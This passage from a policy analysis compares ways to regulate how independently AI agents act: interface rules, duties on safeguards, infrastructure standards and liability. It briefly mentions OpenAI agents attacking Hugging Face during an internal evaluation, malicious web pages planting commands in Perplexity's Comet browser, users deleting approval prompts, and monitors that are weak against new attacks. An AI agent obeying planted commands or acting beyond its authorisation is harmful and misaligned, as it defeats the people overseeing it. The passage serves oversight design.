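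This procedure measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which is a poor measure of how much it does without asking. An agent might need a lot of help with invoices and still send £1 million without approval. An evaluator who certifies a maximum level should give the agent opportunities to exceed it, and check that the scaffold stops it from doing so.

Ordinary software could enforce a limit on how independently an agent acts. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an authorisation scheme that separates what an agent may do from how independently it may do it. An agent might have permission to pay suppliers, but only after a person or an equivalent outside check confirms each payment. The system that grants the permission could apply this limit whatever the agent's interface looked like.

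### Agents with no screen to regulate

Some agents have no human user. When the accounts agent starts a sub-agent to read an invoice, the sub-agent's only user is another agent. A regulator can still reach the sub-agent indirectly, by requiring the accounts agent's screen to show what its sub-agents did. This is much harder if the sub-agent belongs to another company and returns only an answer.

Background agents may have a well-designed interface that nobody is watching. Staufer and colleagues identified six business platforms whose agents can start without human involvement when an email arrives or a database changes. An approval prompt would make such an agent wait until someone responded, possibly for a whole weekend. Spending limits and alerts suit it better, provided that the company names somebody to receive the alerts.

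When agents deal with each other, each overseer sees only one side. Suppose the packaging supplier's agent offers a 2% discount for payment within the hour, and the accounts agent accepts. The clerk can see the offer but not whether the other agent had authority to make it. The agents might make a bad deal even if both companies' interfaces satisfy every rule. Shared identifiers and delegation records would help, because each agent's software could check them before accepting an offer.

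The people an agent affects may have no interface either. If the agent wrongly withholds a payment, the supplier can't open the clerk's screen. Shi and DiFranzo argue that such a person may need to know only what the agent did to them, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected. An email could give the supplier this information, but none of the six design patterns in the interface proposal requires such an email.

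Users can modify open-source agents. Seven of the 30 agents in the index have a public scaffold or framework, so a programmer could download the code and delete the approval prompt in minutes. A law could require the published version to include the prompt and hold a company responsible for the consequences of removing it, but it could do little about someone who removes it at home. A bank could still refuse an unauthorised payment from the modified agent, which is a good reason to keep some controls outside the software that users can edit.

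Laboratories also use agents internally before releasing them. The index excludes these agents because they are not public products, and a rule that applies at the point of sale would miss them too. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal evaluation. Staff who oversee such agents need logs and stop controls at least as much as the clerk does, but to require them, legislators would have to extend the duty to development and testing. Other companies could begin voluntarily with the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the same five autonomy levels to classify the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves.

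### Compared with other kinds of regulation

A government could also require particular safeguards inside agents, set standards for shared infrastructure, or make companies pay for the harm their agents cause. Each approach has a different weakness.

| | Visibility to outsiders | Cost | Ease of evasion | Speed of obsolescence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface rules | A customer can see the feature, but must test it to know that it works | Low for a display, higher for the mechanism, plus the overseer's time | Easy if nobody tests | Fast for named features, slower for required results |
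| Duties on safeguards | Low without access to the model or scaffold | High, because testing needs specialists | Harder if testers vary their attacks | Fast, because attackers adapt |
| Infrastructure standards | High for banks and websites that check each request | High at first, then shared by many companies | Hard where services refuse unidentified agents, easy elsewhere | Slow, though a bad standard is also slow to replace |
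| Liability | Low until harm occurs and somebody investigates | Low for regulators, unpredictable for firms | Possible through contracts, or by companies with no assets | Slow, because courts can apply general duties to new products |

The case for interface rules is strongest for tasks in which the overseer has information that the software lacks. For example, a clerk may be the only one who knows that a packaging supplier's owner has just retired, which makes a new account number plausible. The rules are also relatively easy to introduce, since one firm can change its product without waiting for banks or other developers.

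Interface rules tend to become outdated, which is a serious disadvantage. A law written around approval prompts, for example, could have prohibited Claude Code's auto mode. Cookie banners lasted longer, but the European Commission now wants browsers to send people's choices to websites automatically. *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe's Cookie Banner Problem* (Kollnig, 2026) explains that member states proposed dropping this plan in June 2026. Their October negotiating position, which is not yet law, would still let people refuse with one click and prohibit websites from asking again for four months, according to KOSMO's *Datenschutz oder Profit*.

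Advertisers ignored an earlier browser signal, Do Not Track, according to *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*. Another company's sub-agent could likewise ignore a stop command, so a control also needs a rule requiring whoever receives the command to obey it.

The case for imposing direct duties on safeguards is strongest where a person can't react in time or wouldn't recognise the danger. Staufer and colleagues report that security researchers found malicious web pages could plant commands in Perplexity's Comet browser. The user might see nothing suspicious, so a duty to limit what the browser can do after reading an untrusted page would protect her better than another warning. Such duties can also apply inside laboratories. But a regulator has to know which safeguards work, and a firm that trains its monitor on the official test attacks may remain vulnerable to new ones.

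Infrastructure standards make the most sense for agents that deal with strangers. In the index, six of the 30 agents presented themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. A website can check every signed request automatically, without relying on the clerk's attention. But it is difficult to get enough websites and banks to check signatures, and an agent that logs in with the clerk's password bypasses the system altogether.

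Liability is most useful for harms that nobody thought to write a rule about. It gives the software firm a reason to fix faults that no inspector has listed, and it can protect people who never see the agent's screen. A supplier who loses money can sue without showing that the firm broke an interface rule, but she has to find out whose agent caused the loss and prove that it did. She may need the agent's logs for either step, and the company she is suing may be the only one that has them.
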